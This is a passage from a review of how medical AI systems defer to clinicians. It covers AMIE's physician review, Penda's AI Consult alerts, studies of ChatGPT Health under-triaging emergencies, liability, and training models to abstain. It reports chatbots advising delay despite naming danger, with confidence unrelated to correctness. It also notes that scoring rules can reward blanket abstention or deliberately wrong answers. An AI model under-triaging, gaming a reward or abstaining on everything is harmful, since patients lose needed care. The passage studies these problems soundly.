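| Cases where the reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |

The last row casts doubt on the idea that a physician's approval makes the system safe. The reviewers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Independent physicians also judged that in 43.3% of AMIE's cases, the reviewer had not edited the message to the patient appropriately. Part of the explanation may be that AMIE's diagnoses were already good, so changes were more likely to make them worse. The reviewers also had no training for the task, and may have disagreed with the independent physicians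 about what a good note should contain.

Reviewers did consistently correct details that AMIE had invented or left out. In one note, AMIE omitted a patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. A reviewer can find such an omission only by reading the transcript as well as the note.

Reviewers also often added advice to seek more urgent care. A SOAP note has no separate line for urgency, and one of AMIE's published notes did not mention that the patient might need to go into hospital. In interviews, reviewers said the system gave them too few ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. This gap is serious when review is delayed, because a patient with chest pain can't wait for a physician to open the file.

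Other systems bring the clinician in sooner. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. Mo excludes high-risk conversations and assigns each of the others to a general practitioner, who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over at any time. ASHABot, which answers questions from community health workers in India, passes those it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply. Both systems need clinicians to be available when the question arrives, whereas Google's design does not.

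The comparison with clinicians probably makes AMIE look better than it should. The clinicians typed to strangers under rules they had never practised, and less experienced physicians in particular are used to telling patients what they think. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study and employs all its authors.

### AMIE with real patients

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE on 100 patients at a primary care clinic in Boston. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment they had already booked. This version gave patients possible diagnoses, with a caution to discuss them with their clinician. A physician watched every conversation by video and could stop it if the patient seemed to be in danger or distress.

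The supervising physicians never had to stop a conversation. On three occasions they spoke to patients about what had been said, to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation had not happened yet. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who attended their appointment. Independent physicians rated its treatment plans about as appropriate and safe as the clinicians' plans, but less practical and less cost-effective.

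The handover itself was less reliable. Clinicians received a transcript and a summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they completed (27%), they reported not having had a chance to read either. The true share may differ because 38 surveys were missing. An unread handover can't change the clinician's decision, so if it contains a warning, the system has to record whether somebody has opened it.

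The study also shows that screening patients by their records can miss some who are out of scope. The researchers excluded mental health problems and known pregnancies, based on the stated reason for each appointment. During the chat, however, two patients wanted to discuss an excluded concern that differed from the reason on file. A system that screens patients by their records should therefore check again during the conversation.

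### AI Consult: interrupting only when it matters

At Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, the clinician decides first, and software called AI Consult alerts them if it finds a problem. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of study and a year of supervised practice and then treat patients of all ages. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o.

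Each time a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the model reviews what they have written. It returns one of three colours, usually within three seconds:

- Green means no concern and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means a moderate concern. A bell appears, and the clinician can choose whether to open it.
- Red means a possible danger to the patient. A window opens, and the clinician has to acknowledge it before continuing, but can still keep the original decision.

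Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard a whooshing sound in an infant's chest and credits AI Consult with prompting her to act on it. She referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She said she would have missed it on any other day.

The hardest part was deciding when to interrupt the clinician. Penda first considered checking each record only when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to change. Early versions showed a red alert when the patient's history was incomplete, which happened so often that clinicians might have started ignoring the alerts. Penda relaxed that rule but kept a red alert for missing vital signs, because nobody can assess a patient properly without them.

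### Results in Nairobi

Penda randomly assigned about half of its clinicians to have AI Consult, and Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. Outside physicians rated a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. The figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Two physicians rating the same record often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

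The alerts changed very little until Penda gave clinicians coaching and feedback. In the first weeks, the last response on some part of the record was still red in 35–40% of visits, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then appointed experienced users to coach their colleagues and told each clinician how they compared with others. The share fell to 20% among clinicians with AI and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% during the first month and 13% afterwards.

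The colours predicted treatment errors, but not reliably. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of the visits where the treatment stayed red, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. The model receives only what the clinician types, so a green tick gives false reassurance if the clinician missed a sign or didn't record it. None of the three colours means "unable to assess", and a patient outside the model's competence can still receive a green tick.

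*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), a later randomised trial, measured patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore did not show that AI Consult helps patients recover. Failures were rarer than the researchers had expected, which made a modest benefit hard to detect.

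Records were better in the group with AI, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts | | What clinicians did | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | | Followed it fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | | Followed it in part | 573 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 42 | | Did not follow it | 232 |

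The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified for 716 of the 1,000 alerts. It rated the advice in only 82 alerts as less than safe, so at least 634 of the unjustified responses were to safe advice. The main problem in Nairobi was therefore that clinicians relied too little on good advice, the opposite of automation bias. Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives for clinicians to follow the alerts, which may partly explain why so few followed them fully.

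It might be better to send an unresolved red alert to a senior colleague while the patient is still in the clinic, rather than back to the clinician who made the original decision, as AI Consult does. Making clinicians obey red alerts would be wrong, because about 4% of the advice was unsafe or inappropriate.

### How many cases a clinician can check

Review takes time, so a system that depends on it can grow only as fast as the supply of reviewers. Vedadi and colleagues found that a physician needed about 40% less time to review one of AMIE's cases than physicians in an earlier study needed for a whole text consultation. At that rate, a physician could handle about 1.7 times as many patients. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, a review would take 12, and 30 reviews would fill six hours.

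Those hours may also be more tiring. Reviewers told Vedadi and colleagues that reading and editing the notes took considerable effort, and AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'. In the survey by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians rated cases as slightly harder after a deferral (1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4) than without AI (1.17). A clinician who receives only the deferred cases also no longer gets easy cases in between.

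Chow's rule, from the first section, assigns every deferral the same penalty. But each additional deferral does more harm as reviewers run out of time, because they either read less carefully or keep patients waiting. Before setting the threshold, a hospital should therefore decide how many cases its clinicians can review properly in a day. If the model defers more cases than that, the hospital needs more reviewers or should use the model for fewer patients. Lowering the threshold until the queue disappears would send the model's doubtful answers to patients unreviewed.

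### Who is liable for a case the model hands over

Vedadi and colleagues leave responsibility for every decision with the reviewing physician. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) object to such arrangements. They argue that clinicians can absorb the legal blame for a system they did not choose, can't inspect and have little time to check, as a heat sink absorbs unwanted heat from a machine. They compare this with Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions gave up control less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to do anything.

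In England and Wales, the clinician is the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the software company has to prove that the product was defective, which is expensive and difficult with an opaque model. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Proving that a clinician was negligent takes less evidence. The clinician's employer usually pays, but only after a finding that the clinician was at fault. The clinician can ask the software company to contribute, unless the company's contract excludes this.

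The objection is weaker when a model withholds its answer and a clinician assesses the patient as usual, because the clinician has the same means to check as in any other case. Holding the clinician responsible for the decision then seems fair, provided the handover was clear and arrived in time. The objection is stronger when the clinician is approving a model's draft. AMIE's reviewers had the full transcript and could arrange a consultation, which is more than a bare score offers, but they could not examine the patient. Their edits to the diagnosis also did more harm than good.

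Even a plain deferral can shift blame unfairly onto clinicians. If the message makes them more likely to leave a condition untreated, the hospital's records will show only that the model abstained and the clinician made a mistake. A clinician who rightly ignores one of the 4% of red alerts that are unsafe or inappropriate will also be on record as dismissing a warning. To avoid such a record, clinicians might follow bad advice. Hospitals can reduce both problems by recording exactly what the clinician saw, and by looking for patterns across many deferred cases before they blame an individual.

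Lawton and colleagues propose designs that leave more judgement to the clinician. For a patient with diabetes, software could predict how each treatment would affect blood sugar and the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the patient and the clinician. They also discuss a proposal for clinicians and software companies to share the cost of harm through a joint insurance scheme, and suggest that the United Kingdom may need to extend product liability to software. Clinicians would still need enough time and information to prevent mistakes, even with insurance.

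## ChatGPT Health and emergencies it did not escalate

When a consumer chatbot advises someone to wait, usually no clinician reviews that advice before the patient decides whether to follow it.

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a feature of its chatbot, on 7 January 2026. One of its stated purposes is to suggest how urgently people should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). ChatGPT Health under-triaged about half of the emergencies in their test, advising less urgent care than the patient needed.

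The researchers wrote 30 scenarios covering 21 areas of medicine. Each had one version with only symptoms and history, and another that added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. They submitted each of these 60 vignettes in 16 variants, which produced 960 responses. The variants changed the patient's race and sex, and some added an obstacle to care or a remark, such as a friend saying the symptoms were nothing serious. The prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating from 0 to 100%, and one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

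Three physicians set the correct answers using clinical guidelines. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct answer.

| Correct advice | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | – |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
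| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48.4% | – | 51.6% |

The errors tended towards the middle of the scale. All 33 under-triaged emergencies received a C, and most of the 83 over-triaged mild cases received a B. Race and sex had no significant effect, although the study was too small to rule one out. A remark from a friend or relative changed the advice mainly in cases with two acceptable answers, and nearly all the changed answers were still acceptable.

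### An asthma attack that could not wait two days

One emergency vignette describes a 36-year-old with asthma who has been wheezing for 12 hours and has used a rescue inhaler four times. The patient's blood oxygen is 93–94%, and their peak flow, which measures how fast they can breathe out, is 62% of their personal best. Their blood carbon dioxide is 46 mmHg, just above the normal range. People usually breathe faster during an asthma attack, which lowers carbon dioxide, so even a slightly raised level suggests that the patient is tiring and that their breathing may soon fail.

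ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours in 13 of the 16 variants. In one explanation, it called the carbon dioxide "an early sign you're not ventilating well", then added that the findings "don't prove immediate respiratory failure". In several others, it treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. That ability reflects the patient's present condition, whereas the carbon dioxide is a warning about the next few hours.

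The other emergency was a 23-year-old with early diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids caused by a lack of insulin. The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) shows that ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 16 variants without laboratory results, but in only 11 of the 16 with them. In some of the five wrong answers, ChatGPT Health named the condition and then described the patient's normal potassium and kidney results as reassuring.

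These answers show why it helps to test identifying danger, stating uncertainty and choosing the urgency of care as separate abilities. ChatGPT Health often identified the danger. Its stated confidence differed little between correct answers (79.3% on average) and wrong ones (76.1%), according to the study's *Peer Review File* (2026). Among variants of the same vignette, confidence did not predict which answers were correct. A confidence threshold would therefore have done little to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. ChatGPT Health failed most clearly in choosing the urgency, because its explanations contained reasons for emergency care that its advice did not reflect.

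The same failure occurs in psychiatry, though less often. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found that the chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by recommending an assessment within 24–48 hours. Their explanations often described the person as severely deteriorating, but justified the delay by the absence of suicidal intent or violence. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23 answers, and in 95.6% of their answers overall. The other 763 of their 786 wrong answers were too urgent.

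ChatGPT Health also has a banner linking to a suicide crisis line, which appeared unpredictably. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. Across the seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts that Ramaswamy and colleagues tested, it appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) where the person had a method in mind and 25 of 128 (20%) where they did not. The researchers describe the pattern as inverted relative to severity, but these counts suggest that the banner had little relationship to severity.

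### Why a small risk can require emergency care

As the first section showed, it is sometimes right to act on a less probable answer, because missing a disease can do far more harm than a false alarm. In triage, the right advice also depends on how much harm a delay would do.

In an invented example, a patient has either a mild illness or a condition that can kill within a day. If the illness is mild, an unnecessary emergency visit has a loss of 1 and an unnecessary appointment within 48 hours a loss of 0.2. If the condition is dangerous, staying at home has a loss of 200. Waiting for the appointment has a loss of 150, because some patients would be seen in time, and going to the emergency department has no additional loss. If p is the chance of the dangerous condition, the expected losses are:

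- staying at home: 200p
- appointment within 24–48 hours: 0.2(1 − p) + 150p
- emergency department now: 1 − p

| Chance of the dangerous condition | Stay at home | Appointment in 24–48 hours | Emergency department now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 10.00 | 7.69 | 0.95 |

Suppose a model is 95% confident that the illness is mild, and its confidence is accurate. It would meet a confidence threshold of 0.95, but advising an appointment would have about eight times the expected loss of sending the patient to the emergency department. With these losses, emergency care is the best advice whenever the risk exceeds about 0.53%, so the model should advise something else only if it is more than 99.4% sure that the illness is mild.

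The appointment is the best choice only when the risk is between 0.40% and 0.53%, because it provides little protection against a condition that can kill within a day. For a suspicious mole, waiting two days does almost no harm, so an appointment would be the best advice over a much wider range of risks.

The cut-off depends on value judgements and local conditions. If crowding in an emergency department raised the loss for an unnecessary visit from 1 to 3, the cut-off would rise from 0.53% to 1.8%. Over-triage also matters, because sending many mildly ill people to hospital can delay care for others.

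The calculation can easily go wrong for an unfamiliar patient. Suppose the true risk of a dangerous condition is 2% but the model estimates 0.2%. Its confidence that the illness is mild is then 99.8% instead of 98%, a difference that an ordinary calibration test could easily miss. But the best advice for this patient is to go to the emergency department, and advice based on the model's estimate would be to stay home. A triage system therefore needs a good estimate of the risk of each dangerous condition. ChatGPT Health didn't provide this, because the confidence it reported was for its choice of letter.

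### Two illnesses and a forced letter

The 52% figure comes from only two illnesses, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 failures. A reviewer of the study objected that the 16 variants hardly changed the answers, so they are not 16 independent tests. Ramaswamy and colleagues responded to concerns about the small number of emergencies by adding stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health gave the correct advice in all 128 responses for these four illnesses. Across all six illnesses, it under-triaged in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. The extra tests took place more than two weeks later, possibly on an updated model.

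The study also does not show that the asthma and diabetes patients were off-distribution. Both diseases are common, and a language model's training data almost certainly includes many descriptions of them. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that the training data may contain too few cases at the extremes of urgency, but they did not examine that data. The model may have learned the relevant information but weighed it badly. Tests on children or in other languages might reveal more about how it handles unfamiliar patients, and Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* mentions plans for both.

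The same reviewer pointed out that OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that people will use it for triage anyway, and that OpenAI's health benchmark, HealthBench, includes emergency referrals.

The most detailed criticism is that the prompt demanded a single-letter answer and did not let the chatbot ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested six later models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same 60 vignettes. They used one variant of each vignette and changed the format but not the medical facts.

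| Format | Acceptable advice, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 81.8% | 17% |
| Patient's own style, one letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient's own style, free answer | 78.7% | 50% |

Allowing free answers therefore did not correct the models' errors in this test. It did in another test, which used a different asthma scenario. There, three of five models chose emergency care in 0–24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter and in 100% when they could answer freely. A single prompt is a poor basis for estimating how often a chatbot misses emergencies.

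All the free answers counted as under-triage in the 50% figure recommended same-day care, which the scoring models classed as "within 24–48 hours". Same-day care is too slow for someone whose breathing may fail, but it is safer than waiting two days. A physician who did not know the scores judged 20 of 23 sampled answers safe, though the sample was not limited to emergencies.

With the original prompt, the later models chose emergency care in all 12 responses to the asthma vignette that included test results, whereas ChatGPT Health had done so in 3 of 16. But the later models under-triaged the symptoms-only version in 8 of 12 responses. Fraile Navarro and colleagues compare the later models' overall under-triage rate of 17% with 25% for ChatGPT Health, which under-triaged one of the four emergencies in the variant they used. This comparison favors ChatGPT Health because that variant was the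 only one of 16 in which it chose emergency care for the symptoms-only asthma vignette.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. OpenAI has since announced a dedicated space for sharing medical records, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* More records may not make emergency advice safer. In the original study, adding test results and other findings raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9%, mainly by reducing over-triage of mild cases. But under-triage of emergencies rose from 46.9% to 56.2%, a difference that could be due to chance.

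### Why "see a doctor" is neither a hedge nor an escalation

In the retest, 60% of free-text answers recommended more urgent care depending on something the patient could check or report. This can be a useful hedge because the patient learns what would change the advice. A plain "see a doctor" includes no such condition and no indication of how uncertain the answer is. It also fits both option B in the original test, which allows a wait of several weeks, and option C, which allows two days at most.

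The conditions must appear while there is still time to act. Being unable to speak in full sentences is a late sign of severe asthma, and the patient's raised carbon dioxide is already a reason to go to hospital. It would be better to hedge and escalate together by telling the patient that the carbon dioxide may mean they are tiring, that nobody can tell from a message how quickly this will get worse, and that they should go to the emergency department now.

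"See a doctor" also fails as an escalation because it does not send the case to anyone. The patient has to find a doctor, wait perhaps a week for an appointment and explain the problem again. NHS 111 online, the symptom checker of Britain's National Health Service, can send people to one of its own nurses. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* found that NHS 111 online under-triaged one of five emergencies, a sudden rise in eye pressure that can cause blindness. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini both recommended the emergency department for this patient, while NHS 111 recommended a call with a nurse, who could have corrected the mistake. A chatbot's under-triage has no such check unless its developer arranges for a clinician to take over.

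### When people leave out important facts

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably get no better results than their vignettes did, because people leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask questions. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), mostly supports the first view, although it used models from 2024.

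The trial gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios. For each one, they had to decide what care they needed and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search. Each group completed 600 scenarios.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
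|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People using chatbots chose the right level of care about as often as the control group but were less likely to name a relevant condition. All groups tended to underestimate urgency.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message was incomplete, and users added further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of all conversations, compared with 95% when they had the full scenario. Even when the chatbots mentioned one, many users left it out of their final answer. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, only a third of which were relevant, so a longer list would not necessarily have helped users.

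In the invented example above, leaving out one symptom could lower the estimated risk from 5% to 0.1% and change the advice from going to the emergency department to staying at home. Even a model that is well calibrated for the symptoms it is given can underestimate the risk to someone who left one out, so a chatbot should ask about symptoms that would reveal a dangerous condition before it reassures anyone.

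Even with complete messages, the advice could still be wrong. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. One was told to go to the emergency department, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, more often than the human participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios people would find difficult. A developer that tests a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss the difficulties people have using it. Even the human participants had advantages over actual patients, since they could reread a complete description of their symptoms and were not ill or frightened. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji argues that the decisive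 test is triage in the real world, where clinicians currently have the advantage.

### Harm from what an answer leaves out

Under-triage is a form of omission, because the patient does not receive advice they need. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, measured omissions across a wider range of medical advice. They adapted 100 questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford into cases. For each case, physicians rated dozens of possible actions by how much harm a patient could suffer if a doctor took an inappropriate action or failed to take a necessary one.

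The researchers then compared the advice of 20 language models and four specialised clinical tools with these ratings. Depending on the system, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order an important test.

These rates probably overstate the danger to patients. The automated grader often counted an action as missing if the advice only implied it, and many omissions were of counselling or follow-up that a doctor might add. The questions also came from doctors and were mostly about non-urgent problems, so the results do not measure how often a chatbot would miss an emergency.

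*IatroBench* (2026) found a similar imbalance in six models, using an AI model as the judge. GPT-5.2, one of the two models its researchers had ranked as most safety-trained, scored an average of 0.09 for harmful advice and 1.13 for harmful omissions. Training a model to avoid saying anything dangerous may therefore not reduce harmful omissions, the larger source of harm.

Wu and colleagues also calculated that giving patients no advice at all could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than the advice of any model in the main comparison. Abstaining on every case would therefore have been worse than giving even the weakest model's advice, unless someone else took over.

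## Training language models to abstain, from exam questions to epilepsy prescribing

A language model should abstain only when it is likely to be wrong or lacks the facts it needs. Developers can look for signs of uncertainty in an existing model's answers, or teach the model when to abstain through training or new instructions.

### Forty-one answers to one exam question

Singhal, Azizi and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models encode clinical knowledge*, tried the first approach with Flan-PaLM, a Google model now long out of date. They tested it on MedQA, which contains multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same question can produce different reasoning each time. The researchers sampled 41 answers to each question and used the number that agreed as a measure of the model's confidence.

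Flan-PaLM answered 67.6% of all the questions correctly. When it deferred the 45% with the least agreement, its accuracy on the rest rose to 82.5%, which still left more than one in six of those answers wrong. Agreement was a useful signal, since these figures imply that the model was right on only about half of the deferred questions.

Agreement among samples measures how consistently a model gives an answer, and a model can be consistently wrong. All 41 samples come from the same network, trained on the same data. If that training gives each sample a 95% chance of recommending a drug that is wrong for a certain group of patients, about 39 of the 41 samples will agree on the wrong drug for those patients. Taking 1,000 samples would only measure the 95% more precisely.

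### Epilepsy drugs for children in Uganda

Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, found consistent errors of this kind. Nearly 80% of people with epilepsy live in low- and middle-income countries, where specialists are scarce and general clinicians often have to choose the drugs. The researchers used clinic notes from two cohorts at Ugandan referral centres, cohort A with 332 patients and cohort B with 367, almost all of them children.

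For each visit, a language model read the notes and the earlier prescriptions, then suggested three regimens drawn from ten drugs. A suggestion counted as correct if it contained exactly the drugs the physician prescribed, whatever the dose. The main results cover each patient's first three visits.

The researchers started with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and a prompt written with clinicians' help. One of the model's three suggestions was correct at 66% to 76% of visits in cohort A. Two paediatric neurologists then reviewed 60 visits and found recurring errors that reflected Western prescribing habits or a poor reading of the patient's history. The model recommended drugs that were hard to get in Uganda, treated discontinued drugs as current, and avoided drug combinations when a child's history called for one. One neurologist noted that valproate is easier to obtain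 than levetiracetam because the national formulary provides it.

The neurologists accepted the model's suggestions in 104 of 120 judgements, even though the researchers had chosen 13 of the 20 patients because the model had not matched their physician's prescription, so a mismatch doesn't always mean that the model's suggestion was bad. Matching the physician doesn't prove that a suggestion was good either, since the physician may have had to choose from the drugs the pharmacy stocked.

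### Learning from 50 patients

The researchers' system, MANANA, leaves the network unchanged and improves its written instructions. It learned from 50 patients in cohort A over 15 rounds of ten visits each. The same language model plays three roles:

1. The predictor reads the notes and suggests three regimens.
2. The inspector compares them with the physician's prescription and writes a proposed lesson.
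3. The architect revises the instructions, but adds a lesson only if more than one visit supports it.

The last condition reduces the risk that one unusual child will lead to a general rule. In the more accurate version, the instructions set up about five assistants, each extracting one kind of information from the notes. Clinicians can read the instructions and object to them, which they could not do with a network's weights.

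Each round produces a new version of the instructions. The system keeps the five versions that did best on another 20 patients and runs all of them on every new visit. A version gives 0.85 of its vote to its first suggestion, 0.11 to its second and 0.04 to its third. The confidence in a regimen is the weighted average of these votes:

confidence = sum over versions of (weight of version × its vote for the regimen).

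Suppose the five versions have equal weight. If four rank valproate first and one ranks it second, the confidence is 0.2 × (4 × 0.85 + 0.11) = 0.70. If two rank it first, two rank it second and one omits it, the confidence is 0.38. If all five rank it first, the confidence is 0.85. It can exceed that only if a version lists the same drugs more than once, perhaps at different doses. The system defers to a specialist on a visit when its confidence is below a chosen threshold.

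The versions have learned different amounts about Ugandan practice, so disagreement between them may be more informative than disagreement among repeated samples from one prompt. But they share a network and the same 50 patients, so they can still all be wrong at once.

### How often the system matched the physician

The table shows how often the system's first choice matched the prescription at the visits it did not defer.

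| Visits kept | Cohort A: share kept | Cohort A: matches | Cohort B: share kept | Cohort B: matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 70% | 100% | 75% |
| Confidence at least 0.85 | 56% | 86% | 56% | 92% |
| Most confident half | 50% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Confidence at least 0.90 | 33% | 94% | 40% | 96% |
| Most confident quarter | 25% | 96% | 25% | 99% |
| Confidence at least 0.95 | 14% | 97% | 18% | 99% |

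The abstract's main figures, 95% for the most confident half of visits and 99% for the most confident quarter, come from cohort B. Confidence separates the visits well, since in the half that the system would defer, its first choice matched only about 50% of prescriptions in cohort A and 55% in cohort B.

However, many of the visits were easy to predict. Physicians left the drugs unchanged at 85.1% of second and third visits in cohort A, so copying the last prescription would have matched that share with a single guess. MANANA, with three guesses, matched between about 77% and 92%, depending on the version and the analysis. When the physician did change the drugs, its three suggestions included the new regimen at only 39.0% of visits in cohort A and 55.6% in cohort B. The deferral results combine both kinds of visit, so high confidence may often mean only that the prescription will stay the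 same. A clinic would need to know whether the system defers on the children whose treatment has to change.

The researchers write in the abstract that the system can "auto-handle" its most confident cases, but their statement on responsible use requires a clinician to oversee every recommendation. Under that rule, a high-confidence case could skip a specialist's review but would still need a clinician's. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the test data to show the trade-off, and they say a clinic would have to set its threshold beforehand and keep checking it.

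### A score that makes abstaining worthwhile

MANANA adds deferral to a finished model, but developers can also reward a model for abstaining during training. According to *No One Size Fits All* (2026), Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that language models make things up because training and tests reward guessing more than admitting uncertainty. For example, an exam that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else encourages guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as abstaining.

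A different scoring rule removes this incentive. It gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the developer requires. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points. An answer with a 95% chance of being right then has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.5, so the model should give it. At 90% the expected score is 0, and at 70% it is −2. This is Chow's rule from the first section on a different scale, with ten deferrals counting as much as one error.

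The rule can also lead a model to abstain on every question. Suppose a model is right on 70% of questions but can't yet tell which ones. Answering scores −2 on average and abstaining scores 0, so the best policy is to always abstain. A high t is therefore useful only once the model can recognise some of its own errors. Every abstention also scores 0, whether a clinician takes over or the patient receives no advice.

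### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and to score that as well. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, do this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²,

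where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities.

If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 70% confidence and 0.40 when it states 100%. Stating the true probability p always gives the highest expected reward, p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

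*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains why the penalty must have a limit. A logarithmic penalty also favours accurate confidence, but it has no upper limit. If a model gives an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and states 50% confidence, its expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. It would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which scores 0. With the Brier score, the 50% answer has an expected reward of 0.25, which is higher than the score for the deliberately wrong answer.

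Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while their method substantially improved it without losing much accuracy. The improvement extended to kinds of questions not in the training data. Their method doesn't set a deferral threshold, so a hospital could choose a different one for each decision.

### Deferring with reasons for and against

A model's stated confidence may be less reliable than a prediction made from its internal activity. Strong, Men and Noble (2025), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, trained a small language model to read reports of spinal scans and judge whether they described a narrowing at a given place. The model wrote a probability in each answer, and a separate classifier calculated another from the hidden states, the numbers inside the network as it produced that answer. The written probabilities had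 a calibration error of 27 percentage points, compared with 1 point for the classifier's.

The system defers when the probability that the narrowing is present is close to 50%. It then gives the reader the model's best reason for thinking the narrowing is present and its best reason against. This approach, called guided deferral, gives the reader more information than the message "the model defers to you" alone. Clinicians described in an earlier section left more conditions untreated after seeing only that message.

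In a pilot study, 20 people judged the 30 most uncertain reports. They saw the guidance only when they disagreed with the model, and could then change their answer. All 20 became more accurate. They were also more likely to change their answer when the model was right than when it was wrong, which suggests that they did not simply follow it. But the participants were biomedical researchers who did not specialise in the spine, and the study didn't compare the guidance with deferral alone. A radiologist had already described each scan in writing, so the task was easier than diagnosing a patient.

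### Exam questions with no right answer

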